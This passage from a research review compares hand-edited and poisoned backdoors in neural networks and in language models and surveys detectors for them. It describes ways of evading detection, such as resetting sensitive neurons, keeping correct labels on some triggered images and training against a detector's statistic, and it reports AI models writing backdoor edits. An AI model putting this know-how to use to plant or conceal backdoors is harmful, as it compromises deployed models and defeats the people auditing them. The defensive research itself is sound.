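Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each network for five passes over the clean test images. Afterward, the edited backdoor had a higher success rate than the learned one in nine of 12 matched pairs, a lower rate in one, and the same rate in two. The rates differed by at most six percentage points. In the fully connected networks, fine-tuning barely weakened either kind of backdoor, and success rates stayed at 91% or more. The table shows the convolutional networks they tested with both fine-tuning and fine-pruning. For fine-pruning, they deleted filters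 until accuracy fell by 5%.

| Images | Trigger | After fine-tuning: learned / edited | After fine-pruning: learned / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 97% / 98% | 69% / 96% |
| SVHN | Random | 97% / 97% | 80% / 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 90% / 95% | 95% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 82% / 88% | 93% / 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 85% / 89% | 96% / 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 96% / 92% | 98% / 81% |

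Guard biases gave surprisingly little advantage over the poisoned networks, which had none. Fine-tuning also restored the accuracy that some edited networks had lost, so an attacker could fine-tune an edited network before delivering it, though this would slightly weaken the backdoor.

Fine-pruning gave opposite results on the two datasets. Edited backdoors survived it better than learned ones on house numbers, by 9 and 27 percentage points, and worse on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 17 points. A likely reason is that the editor chose filters to survive pruning only in the house-number networks, while the CIFAR-10 backdoors depended on whatever filters were already there.

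### Separating the edit from the effort to hide

In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the attacker prepared for the defences when editing networks by hand but made no attempt to hide the learned backdoors. The two groups therefore differed both in how the backdoor was inserted and in whether the attacker prepared. A cleaner experiment would also include learned backdoors with the same preparation and hand edits without it.

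Xu and Koffas study a trained backdoor designed to evade detection. After each round of training, their attack, Grond, finds the neurons whose output can change most sharply with the input and resets their weights to the layer's average. This forces training to spread the backdoor over many neurons instead of a few prominent ones. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. Grond's attacker controls the training run, which someone who only poisons data cannot do, but gradient descent still installs the backdoor.

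Xu and Koffas trained 20 such ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors on them. Neural Cleanse flagged five of the 20 networks at the highest rate, 5%, and one at the lowest, 0.5%. No detector flagged more than five of the 20 at any poisoning rate, and two detectors flagged none. So these detectors can miss backdoors learned from poisoned data, though the fainter, image-wide trigger probably accounts for part of this result.

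### Later comparisons with another hand edit

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* reruns Hong and colleagues' edit on MNIST. The backdoor worked on 94.6% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy from 96.5% to 95.3%, similar to the original results. The paper compares its own attack, DFBA, only with this edit and does not include poisoned networks in the experiments. It cites Hong and colleagues for the claim that poisoning is less robust.

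DFBA is a simpler hand edit. The attacker picks one neuron in each layer before the output, makes the one in the first layer respond only to the trigger, and passes its signal through the others to the target class. Xu and Koffas later tested DFBA and a BadNets backdoor, learned from 5% poisoned data, against the same nine removal defences. Both backdoors were in ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10 and worked on 100% of triggered images before any defence. The table shows the success rates after each defence, with Grond at the same poisoning rate for comparison.

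| Defence | What it does | BadNets (learned) | DFBA (edited) | Grond (trained to hide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Deletes neurons inactive on clean images | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| ANP | Deletes neurons sensitive to harmful weight noise | 1% | 10% | 94% |
| CLP | Deletes channels that can react most sharply to the input | 49% | 10% | 88% |
| RNP | Unlearns and relearns clean data to expose backdoor neurons | 14% | 1% | 85% |
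| Plain fine-tuning | Continues training on clean images | 44% | 10% | 94% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes so as to shrink unusually large weights | 3% | 5% | 80% |
| I-BAU | Trains against input changes that mislead the network | 76% | 100% | 94% |
| FST | Pushes internal features away from their old values | 13% | 58% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it | 13% | 100% | 99% |

The edited backdoor did worse than the learned one against most of the defences that delete neurons, but better against I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), which both have to find harmful inputs first. This fits how DFBA works, since its neurons stay inactive on clean images and deleting any one of them breaks the chain they form. The failed searches are consistent with Hong and colleagues' attempts to reconstruct triggers in fully connected networks, where the edited neurons were also mostly inactive.

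*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* earlier reported that DFBA survives fine-tuning, fine-pruning and CLP, and gave a proof that fine-tuning leaves the edited chain unchanged as long as no clean image activates it. But in Xu and Koffas's experiments, all three defences reduced DFBA's success rate to 10% or less. Their comparison of DFBA with BadNets used the same network design and defences, but different triggers. The DFBA network was also less accurate before any defence, classifying 89.0% of clean images correctly, against 93.1% for the BadNets network.

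Yu and colleagues ran newer detectors on both kinds of backdoor. They used DFBA to edit backdoors into 64 networks, half ResNet18 and half VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs. Their own detector, DFBScanner, uses only the weights and biases of the last layer. It flagged all 64 edited networks and none of the clean ones. MM-BD, which searches for inputs that push one class's score unusually far above the rest, flagged a smaller share of the edited networks (two of 64) than of the clean ones (ten of 52).

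MM-BD flagged 33% of the CIFAR-10 networks with trained backdoors and 41% of the traffic-sign ones. But it also flagged 29% and 18% of the clean networks, so its distinguishing advantage on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.05. DFBScanner caught every trained backdoor in ResNet18, while in VGG16 it caught 80% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on traffic signs. It caught all ten edited VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10, but this is weak evidence that edited backdoors are easier to catch, because a detector with a true rate of 80% would also catch all ten about 11% of the time.

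DFBA is easy to catch with a detector that examines the last layer, because the attacker sets the chain's final weight to a positive value for the target class and an equally large negative value for every other class. Yu and colleagues did not test edits like those of Hong and colleagues, which stay within each layer's existing range. They did test poisoners who try to evade their detector, DFBScanner, by taking the last layer from a clean network and freezing it during training. DFBScanner then caught only 11.7% of the learned backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs.

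## What training on poisoned data leaves behind

An attacker who poisons the training data can hide from DFBScanner by copying the last layer from a clean network, so at least one trace of poisoned training is avoidable. Researchers have studied three others: triggers that nobody planted, poisoned images that cluster apart in the hidden layers, and a few neurons that react unusually strongly to the trigger. These three seem to come more from the choice of poisoned data than from gradient descent itself, because attackers in experiments have weakened each one while still using gradient descent to install the backdoor.

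The traces also differ in where they are found. The clusters appear when someone runs the poisoned training images through the network, so finding them requires the training set, and a hand edit adds nothing to that set. The other two traces are in the network itself, so a hand edit could leave them too.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, searched poisoned networks for other patterns that activate the backdoor, using neither the original trigger nor the training data. Such a pattern would let someone other than the attacker use the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

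Sun and colleagues first made each network less sensitive to small changes in an image by putting a denoiser in front of it, running many noisy copies of each image through both, and taking the most common prediction. A search for misclassified images then had to make changes that a person could see. On poisoned networks, the altered images often contained dense patches of colour similar to the trigger's. The researchers cut these patches out, or made plain patches of the same colour, and pasted them onto other photographs.

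The table shows how often each kind of patch produced the target class. HTBA and CLBD are poisoning attacks that do not rely on wrong labels.

| Poisoning attack | Classes | Planted trigger | Patch found by the search | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 92% | 99% | 20% |
| BadNets | 5 | 73% | 89% | 11% |
| HTBA | 2 | 94% | 100% | 15% |
| HTBA | 5 | 75% | 82% | 14% |
| CLBD | 2 | 90% | 94% | 8% |
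| CLBD | 5 | 59% | 68% | 18% |

In all six cases, the new patch worked better than the planted trigger, and some of the new patches looked nothing like the trigger. Patches made the same way from clean networks caused few errors.

Other people could use the method too. Fifteen volunteers with basic knowledge of machine learning, split into three groups of five, judged whether networks had backdoors. The networks came from TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and poisoned networks. The group that saw the smoothed classifier's altered images was right 89% of the time, compared with 52% for a group that saw only heat maps of the pixels that mattered most. The first group's patches worked on 97% of images in poisoned networks and 6% of images in clean networks.

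Part of this breadth may come from how Sun and colleagues trained their networks. For BadNets and HTBA, they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier. The backdoor had to use features that the network had already learned from ordinary photographs, and many patches may activate the same features. But the search also worked on TrojAI networks, which they had not trained; its average success rate ranged from 82% to 99% across the benchmark's four rounds. All these results concern patch triggers; Sun and colleagues left out the TrojAI networks whose trigger was an image filter.

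Hong and colleagues, who borrowed this search for their own comparison, report no unintended triggers in their hand-edited networks.

### Why a broad trigger is easy to find

A plausible explanation is that poisoned data does not train the network to respond only to the exact trigger. In a BadNets attack, every stamped image has the target label, and the data contains no images that pair a slightly altered trigger with the correct label. A detector that responds to many variations of the trigger fits this data as well as an exact one. Training therefore produces a strong, broad association, and a search can find the backdoor through many different patterns. On this account, a hand-edited backdoor responds to a much narrower range of patterns.

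Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, measured what the first half of this explanation describes. For images with the trigger, they found the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stopped the network from giving the target class. They call the average size of that change the "trigger effective radius". In their experiments, backdoors often tolerated more noise on the trigger than the ordinary task did on its own features.

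A wide radius helps a gradient-based search because the search moves in steps. A search moving along a line in steps of 0.5 cannot jump over a stretch of working triggers that is 1 unit wide, but it will jump over a stretch 0.1 wide about 80% of the time. Smaller steps would help, but they make the search slow and more likely to settle somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for simple functions made of straight pieces, a search from a random start is more likely to reach the best solution when the region around it is wider.

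They then compared ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, training ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each. Differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse separated clean networks from backdoored ones (r² = 0.60). The correlation is fairly strong, but the attacks also used very different triggers, and Neural Cleanse works better on some triggers than others.

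Better evidence comes from changing the radius while keeping the trigger. Zhu and colleagues added training images that had a noisy version of the trigger but the correct label, which taught the network not to respond to noisy versions. One such image for every ten ordinary poisoned ones was enough to shrink the radius, and adding more did not shrink it further. Neural Cleanse then detected the backdoor poorly. Detection improved again when they used larger noise, which leaves a wider radius.

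An attacker who poisons data only contributes training data, and the network learns the backdoor through ordinary gradient descent. This can produce a narrow backdoor, but the attacker can't usefully make it too narrow, because a trigger that tolerates almost no noise is vulnerable to defences that add noise during training.

### Which images the trigger works on

A learned backdoor can also affect images from classes the attacker didn't poison. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) poisoned images from one class of CIFAR-10, intending the trigger to work only on that class. When the trigger was a BadNets patch, the network also misclassified 54% of triggered images from the other classes as the target class, an effect they call collateral damage.

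Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) builds on MM-BD, a detector that looks for one class that can reach an unusually high score. An ordinary class with very distinctive features can also reach such a score and mask the backdoor's real target class, so CSO tries to remove the contribution of those features.

A linear classifier gives the simplest example. For inputs of length 1, a class's highest possible score is the length of its weight vector. Suppose a clean class has a vector of length 10, made entirely of ordinary features. The target class's vector combines ordinary features of length 6 with a backdoor component of length 5 at right angles to them, so its length is √(36 + 25), or about 7.8, and the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search may use only directions at right angles to each class's ordinary features, the clean class scores 0 and the target scores 5. In a real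 network, ordinary features are harder to separate from the backdoor, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from a few clean images per class and add a penalty when the search uses them.

To reduce the collateral damage, they added correctly labelled triggered images from the other classes. The table shows the effect of adding more of these images while keeping the mislabelled ones at 0.1% of the training set.

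| Correctly labelled triggered images, as a share of the training set | Success on the intended class | Collateral damage | Detected by MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 54% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 92% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 0.30% | 89% | 12% | 46% |

Detection fell by half while the attack hardly weakened. This supports the broad-association explanation, although the added images may also have weakened the trigger's signal overall. Something besides collateral damage seems to be involved, since detection kept falling in the last two rows after the damage had levelled off.

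### Is a hand-edited backdoor narrower?

The second half of the explanation has much less supporting evidence. Zhu and colleagues measured the radius of ten trained backdoors but no hand-edited ones. Hong and colleagues' poor search results on edited networks are consistent with a narrow path, but silent neurons would also explain them.

Nor does editing by hand make a trigger narrow. Take a neuron with a weight of 0.15 from each of the 16 pixels in a white 4 × 4 square. The square adds 2.4 to the neuron's input. If nothing else contributes and the neuron has a bias of −t, it is active whenever the patch adds more than t. The smallest change that silences it, measured as ordinary distance in pixel values, is

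radius = (2.4 − t) / (0.15 · √16) = (2.4 − t) / 0.6

With t = 1.2 the radius is 2.0, and any patch more than half as bright as the white square will activate the neuron. With t = 2.2 the radius is only 0.33, and the patch must be at least 92% as bright. Both neurons were edited by hand and differ only in one bias. An editor can choose this value directly, whereas a poisoner can only influence it through training examples. A guard bias would also tend to narrow the trigger, so Hong and colleagues' edited backdoors may well have been narrower than their learned ones, though this is a guess until someone measures both.

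### Clusters in the training data

The best-known trace of poisoning appears in the hidden layers. Suppose a defender runs all the training images labelled "0" through the trained network and records the activations in the last hidden layer. The real zeros usually form one cluster, and the poisoned images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger, form another. Researchers call this latent separability.

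The defence Spectral Signature looks for the direction in which a class's activations vary most, then removes the images that lie farthest along it. Suppose the class has 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, and ordinary activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the trigger shifts the poisoned images by 6 units in one direction, the variance there becomes

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² ≈ 2.7

With 64 hidden neurons, chance would produce a direction with a variance of about 1.6, so the poisoned direction stands out. Five poisoned images would raise the variance along that direction to only 1.18, and the defence would probably miss them. It would also miss 50 poisoned images if the trigger shifted them by 1 unit instead of 6.

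Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggest two reasons why the clusters form. The network may learn a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image. Or it may learn a separate shortcut for triggered images that doesn't depend on their content, in which case nothing draws triggered and clean images together. Both explanations are heuristic, but they led to a way to remove the clusters.

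Qi and colleagues' attacker leaves the correct label on half or more of the triggered images, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. The training images carry only weakened or partial triggers, and the attacker keeps the full trigger for later use. Qi and colleagues compared two such adaptive attacks with six standard ones on CIFAR-10, usually with 150 mislabelled images. The table shows the share of mislabelled images that two defences removed. SPECTRE is a stronger variant of Spectral Signature that first estimates how the clean activations vary.

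| Attack | Removed by Spectral Signature | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 98% | 100% |
| Blend (faint image over the whole picture) | 54% | 96% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs for each image) | 88% | 100% |
| ISSBA (trigger differs for each image) | 64% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 13% | 7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10% | 0% |

The clusters still formed when the trigger varied from image to image, but they nearly disappeared when some triggered images kept their correct labels and the trigger was weakened. Adaptive-Patch lost little effectiveness and still worked on 97.5% of triggered images. Adaptive-Blend worked on 76.5%, compared with 89% for the ordinary blended trigger. Without the correctly labelled images, Adaptive-Blend also worked on 89%, but SPECTRE then removed 67% of its mislabelled images.

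The two groups still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images they had poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between the groups. With as many as 1,000 mislabelled images, the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect.

Choudhary and colleagues mention separable activations as a weakness of poisoning compared with direct edits. This is true of the training data, because an edit leaves no poisoned images there to cluster. The contrast is less clear inside the network. Hong and colleagues deliberately widen the gap between clean and triggered activations until the two hardly overlap, so triggered images should also form a separate cluster in the neurons they edit. The difference is that a poisoned training set gives a defender the triggered images needed to see the clusters.

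### Neurons that react to the trigger

Xu, Koffas and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor in trained networks by measuring how much each neuron's output (or each channel's, in a convolutional layer) changed on average when they added the trigger to an image. In a layer of 512 neurons, the changes were much larger in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and a few neurons in the backdoored networks often changed far more than the rest. This measurement can help explain a backdoor, but it can't be used as a defence because it requires the trigger. Defences that prune or retrain neurons try to find the most affected neurons without the trigger.

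A backdoor with a less visible trigger can still be easy to remove. The input-dependent attack IAD gives each image a different trigger, so it is harder to detect with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a single pattern. But four pruning methods each cut IAD's success rate from 97% to about 1%, while a plain BadNets patch still worked on 34% of images on average. Xu, Koffas and colleagues conjecture that triggers which change the pixels less have to rely on more influential features inside the network.

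Removing the clusters did not remove every other trace. One pruning method left Adaptive-Blend's success rate at almost 100%, but another reduced it to under 2%. Yang and colleagues detected this backdoor in 98% of runs using MM-BD with CSO.

Attackers needed more control over training to avoid creating prominent neurons. The Grond attack, for example, has to reset sensitive neurons after each round of training. Adding this step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove. Yang and colleagues also tested the Bypass attack, which trains the backdoored network together with a second network to make clean and triggered activations hard to tell apart. MM-BD detected none of these backdoors, and CSO raised the detection rate only to 40%.

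All these attacks rely on gradient descent, so gradient descent does not necessarily leave prominent neurons. Hand edits can also leave prominent neurons, such as the chain of single neurons in DFBA.

### How much of the data the attacker poisons

The share of training images that the attacker poisons also affects all these traces. For most of their tests, Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate of around 90%. They later repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using the same two detectors.

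| Attack | Lower poisoning rate | MM-BD: lower rate → 10% | MM-BD with CSO: lower rate → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warping) | 5% | 90% → 98% | 88% → 96% |
| IAD (trigger differs for each image) | 5% | 76% → 88% | 84% → 96% |
| LC (labels stay correct) | 5% | 30% → 78% | 76% → 100% |
| Bpp (coarser colours) | 1% | 0% → 66% | 36% → 88% |

Detection rose in every case, and most for Bpp, whose poisoning rate increased tenfold. The small changes for WaNet could be chance, because each percentage comes from five runs on each of only ten networks. False alarm rates on clean networks were 14% for MM-BD and 4% with CSO, much too low to explain the higher detection rates at 10% poisoning. The pattern fits Seddik and Seddik's one-neuron model, in which the trigger detector grows in proportion to the share of poisoned examples.

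Yang and colleagues give another comparison. The detector UNICORN found 95% of BadNets backdoors in its original paper, where 5% of the data was poisoned, but only 54% in their tests, where 0.1% was poisoned. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different experiments and UNICORN also raised false alarms on 48% of clean networks in their tests.

Some backdoors can be detected even at a low poisoning rate. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or 50 images, the BadNets patch worked on 99.9% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse found it in 90% of runs, but also raised false alarms on 28% of clean networks. When Qi and colleagues used only 50 mislabelled blended images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them.

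Most defences have faced easier tests than these. In their survey, Abad and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated the vast majority only on poisoned images with changed labels, and mostly with simple, visible patches. Hong and colleagues' learned backdoors were also of this kind, and they poisoned at least 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, they needed at least 1,000 poisoned images to match the success rate of the edited backdoor, although Yang and colleagues needed only 50 with a different network and trigger. Part of the gap Hong and colleagues found may therefore come from how heavily they poisoned the data. But a lower poisoning rate alone might not close it, since Neural Cleanse can find a visible patch learned from just 50 images.

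## Detectors that read only the weights, tested on many models

A defender who downloads a finished network has its weights, but usually not the poisoned training data or the trigger. Several research groups have built detectors that need only the weights and tested them on hundreds or thousands of clean and backdoored networks. These detectors can be very accurate on learned backdoors if the defender has similar networks to learn from. Researchers have tested them much less on edited backdoors and have rarely run the same detector on both kinds.

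### A classifier that takes weights as its input

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that takes a network's weights as input and labels the network "clean" or "backdoored". The classifier learns from other networks that already have one of those labels.

They first divide each block of weights by its standard deviation to put the networks on a common scale. If all the networks began as copies of one public network, they also subtract that network's weights. Next they find the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored networks, and keep the 1,000 individual weights in those blocks that best separate them. Finally they fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

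A sum like this can expose a backdoor even when no single weight looks odd. Suppose poisoning raises each of 10,000 weights by 0.0003, while each weight varies between clean networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The change in any one weight is too small to be useful evidence. The sum rises by 3 and, if the weights vary independently, has a standard deviation of 5, so the shift is 0.6 standard deviations, which is still weak evidence. But if all the networks began as copies of one public network and each weight's standard deviation is only 0.005, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The same shift is then six standard deviations, which separates poisoned networks from clean ones almost perfectly.

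### Why the training networks must be comparable

Each coefficient applies to one position in the list of weights, so the networks need the same architecture, and the weight at a given position should have the same function in each network. Networks trained from different random starting weights don't meet the second condition, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If one network has neurons with weights 0.2 and 0.9, another may have the same two neurons in the opposite order and behave identically.

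Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the weights in each block by size, so that both networks give 0.2, 0.9. They measure the effect by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's position, which is useful when the networks were fine-tuned from a common starting point. On one set of such image networks, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

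The method also needs many training networks, because with only a few, some of the millions of weights will separate clean from backdoored networks by chance. With ten networks of each kind, an irrelevant weight has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating them perfectly, so a network with ten million weights would have around 100 such weights. With 25 of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. This fits Huster and colleagues' finding that their method generally needs about 50 training networks, although 20 were enough for some small networks.

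Finally, the detector should be trained on networks whose backdoors resemble the one the defender is looking for. Huster and colleagues tested this on 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing. They trained the detector on networks with one trigger, a checkerboard or a faint watermark, and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the detector had learned something more general than one trigger. But all the backdoors were learned from poisoned data, and the same researchers had trained all the networks.

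### Results from the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI benchmark, which Sun and colleagues used for their trigger search, comes from a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In each round, the organisers released some labelled networks and scored teams' detectors on unseen networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives results for another team's weight detector, which feeds a classifier summary statistics of the weights, such as averages, norms (overall sizes) and eigenvalues.

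| Round | Task | Training networks in Huster and colleagues' study | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | – |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
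| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.72 |

The linear classifier did little better than guessing on round 13, the exception that matters most to a defender. The test networks in that round had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. A shortage of training networks can't fully explain the poor result, because round 15 had almost the same number, also divided among three architectures. A competing method that used a form of trigger reconstruction reached 0.93 on round 13.

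These high AUCs don't guarantee few false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half the backdoored networks at a threshold that flags 1% of the clean ones. Both sets of results include cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, but not a false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that gave every network a 50% chance of being backdoored would score 0.69. The linear classifier scored 1.14 on round 13, and the summary-statistics detector scored 0.97 on round 18, so their probabilities were worse than assigning 50% to every network.

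Reese and colleagues also report that these detectors became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. One possible reason is that a backdoor can spread out in a large network's spare capacity. Another is that more weights mean more possible false clues, so the classifier needs more training networks. But the organisers released fewer training networks over time, in some rounds only one clean and one poisoned. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger networks.

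### Quicker checks of the last layer

A detector can be trained on fewer networks if its designers know in advance which weights to examine. For learned backdoors in image classifiers, they can examine the last layer, which has a separate list of weights for each class. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that in poisoned TrojAI networks, the average weight for the target class tends to be higher than for the other classes.

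Gradient descent can produce this trace directly. When the network trains on a poisoned image and gives the target class a probability p, the update adds a multiple of (1 − p) · f to that class's weights, where f is the list of activations entering the last layer. For example, if f is (0, 2, 5), p is 0.1 and the step size is 0.01, the three weights rise by 0, 0.018 and 0.045. In most image networks these activations are never negative, so such an update never lowers the weights. Ordinary images of the target class have the same effect, but poisoning adds more images with that label, and the poisoned images may activate a separate set of features.

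Yu and colleagues found that the average alone is unreliable. In some networks, training instead raised the target class's bias or changed the spread of its weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore chooses from 62 measures of the last layer to score each class. It compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean networks and flags the network if the two differ too much. They used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the measures and thresholds for each combination of architecture and dataset.

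They then tested DFBScanner on 4,320 networks with trained backdoors and 382 clean ones. It caught 97.2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The false positive rate ranged from zero on MNIST to 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. These error rates are better documented than TrojAI's, but the test favoured the detector. It used the same attacks the detector was tuned on, and 10% of the training data was poisoned, which generally makes backdoors easier to find. Tuning on a random half of the attacks, however, lowered the detection rate on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 90.2% to 88.2%.

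Other weight-based detectors miss different kinds of backdoors. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a detector on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles. For each class, the detector counts unusually strong alignments between the class's final weights and the weights of early layers. It easily found backdoors whose triggers were slight warping (WaNet) or coarser colours (Bpp), but failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's. Neural Cleanse works best on patches, so the two methods could complement each other.

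In language models, the check can be even quicker if the backdoor is in an adapter, a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a standard model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a single statistic that a defender can compute without knowing the trigger, in less than a second for an adapter to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The check stops working once someone merges the adapter into the model, because the defender can no longer read the weight changes separately.

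An attacker who trains the backdoor can also train against the detector. When Yu and colleagues added a penalty that kept each class's last-layer weights and bias close to the average, DFBScanner's detection rate fell to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on traffic signs, while the attack success rate fell by less than three percentage points. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a detector that compares a fine-tuned model with its original. Adding the detector's statistic to the training loss defeated it without weakening the attack. Another attacker froze layers beyond those the detector scans and filled in the frozen block. This evaded detection on all 16 such models but destroyed the backdoor in four of eight. In a test that first rescaled each model's changes to a common size, the detector caught every backdoor and flagged none of six clean models, but six is too few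 to establish a low false positive rate.

### Finding reprogrammed neurons

Zeng and colleagues ran the largest test of a weight-based detector on edited language models. Their edit rewrites fewer than ten nearly idle neurons in a model's last feed-forward layer so that, when the trigger is present, each one pushes the model towards one token (a word or part of a word) of a fixed output. They produced 114 edited versions of three open models and collected 103 unedited public models for comparison. The detectors had no reference model.

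Two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first audited every model. Each audit was a new session of up to two hours. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model but was not given the trigger or the location of any edit.

| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
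| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors raised very few false alarms. If only "edited" counts as an alarm, the distinguishing advantage is 0.72 for Astra and 0.54 for Opus. But Astra never called any model clean, so it could not reassure a defender about a particular model, and Opus called 47 edited models clean.

In an earlier trial, an Opus 5 session found all seven edited neurons in one model, although its instructions happened to mention the location of one of them as an example. A second session, on the unedited version of the same model, mistook an "attention sink" (a token that draws an unusual amount of the model's attention) for tampering. Clean language models contain natural outliers like this, and a detector has to tell them apart from edits.

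Zeng and colleagues also built a conventional classifier. Each neuron in the last feed-forward layer of these models has three lists of weights. The gate and up weights determine how strongly the neuron activates, and the down weights determine what it adds to the model's output. The classifier uses the norm of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). One feature measures how unusual the product of a neuron's three norms is within its layer, and another measures whether the neuron ranks near the top or bottom on all three. The model's score on each feature is the score of its highest-scoring neuron.

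These two features came from asking a language model how to recognise the edits. Zeng and colleagues derived three more from the design of the attack, such as whether a neuron's output weights point towards one particular token. They fitted the classifier on 151 models and tested it on 66.

| Features used | Edited models flagged, of 35 | Unedited models flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Two based on the three norms | 32 | 10 |
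| Three based on the attack's design | 28 | 3 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

The norms alone catch most of the edits, but with a false positive rate of 32%. Adding the features based on the attack's design reduces that rate to 9.7%. Because the test included only 31 unedited models, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 26%.

The test attacks also closely resembled the training attacks. For each pairing of the three base models with the two trigger types, 18 of the 19 edited versions differed only in the settings used to refine the edit, so a random split puts near copies in both the training and test sets. Almost all the unedited models were different from the three base models, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise those three. Holding out one base model entirely would be a stricter test. Zeng and colleagues note that they evaluated the classifier only on this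 family of edits. The language-model audits are less open to this objection because each session involved only one model.

### A few large changes or many small ones

There is a mathematical reason why such a small edit leaves large norms. For an input of length |h|, a neuron's contribution to the output can be at most

gate norm × up norm × down norm × |h|²

Suppose one neuron must contribute a vector of length 12 for an input of length 2. The product of its norms must be at least 12 / 4 = 3. If the products of the other neurons in the layer are all below 1, a defender can find the edited neuron by looking for the largest product. If ten neurons contribute equally to the vector, each needs a product of only 0.3 and might not stand out from the rest.

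Zeng and colleagues proved a general version for their edit. If the attacker uses exactly one neuron per output token, and the contributions are strong and independent enough, every edited neuron must have a product above a minimum value. With more neurons, the guaranteed size of the largest product shrinks in proportion to their number. The proof applies to a simple threshold on the product, not to the fitted classifier, and it does not show that spreading an edit over more neurons would defeat detection.

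Norms are much less useful for detecting learned backdoors. Huster and colleagues expected poisoned networks to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. But the average norms of clean and poisoned image networks from TrojAI overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. A classifier given the norm of each block of weights separately was right 64% of the time. The comparison with Zeng and colleagues is loose, because they measured single neurons rather than whole blocks of weights. Still, it fits the idea that poisoned training makes small changes to many weights, so a detector has to combine many weak signals.

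Editing in a backdoor can change far fewer parameters than poisoned fine-tuning does. Wang, Lu and Li compared poisoned fine-tuning with edits written by five language models, which had the network's weights and a description of the backdoor, but no task data and no way to run the network. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks: a digit reader, an image classifier and a small language model fine-tuned to sort news articles. In the news model, its edit changed 0.02% of the parameters, while poisoned fine-tuning changed 99.84%.

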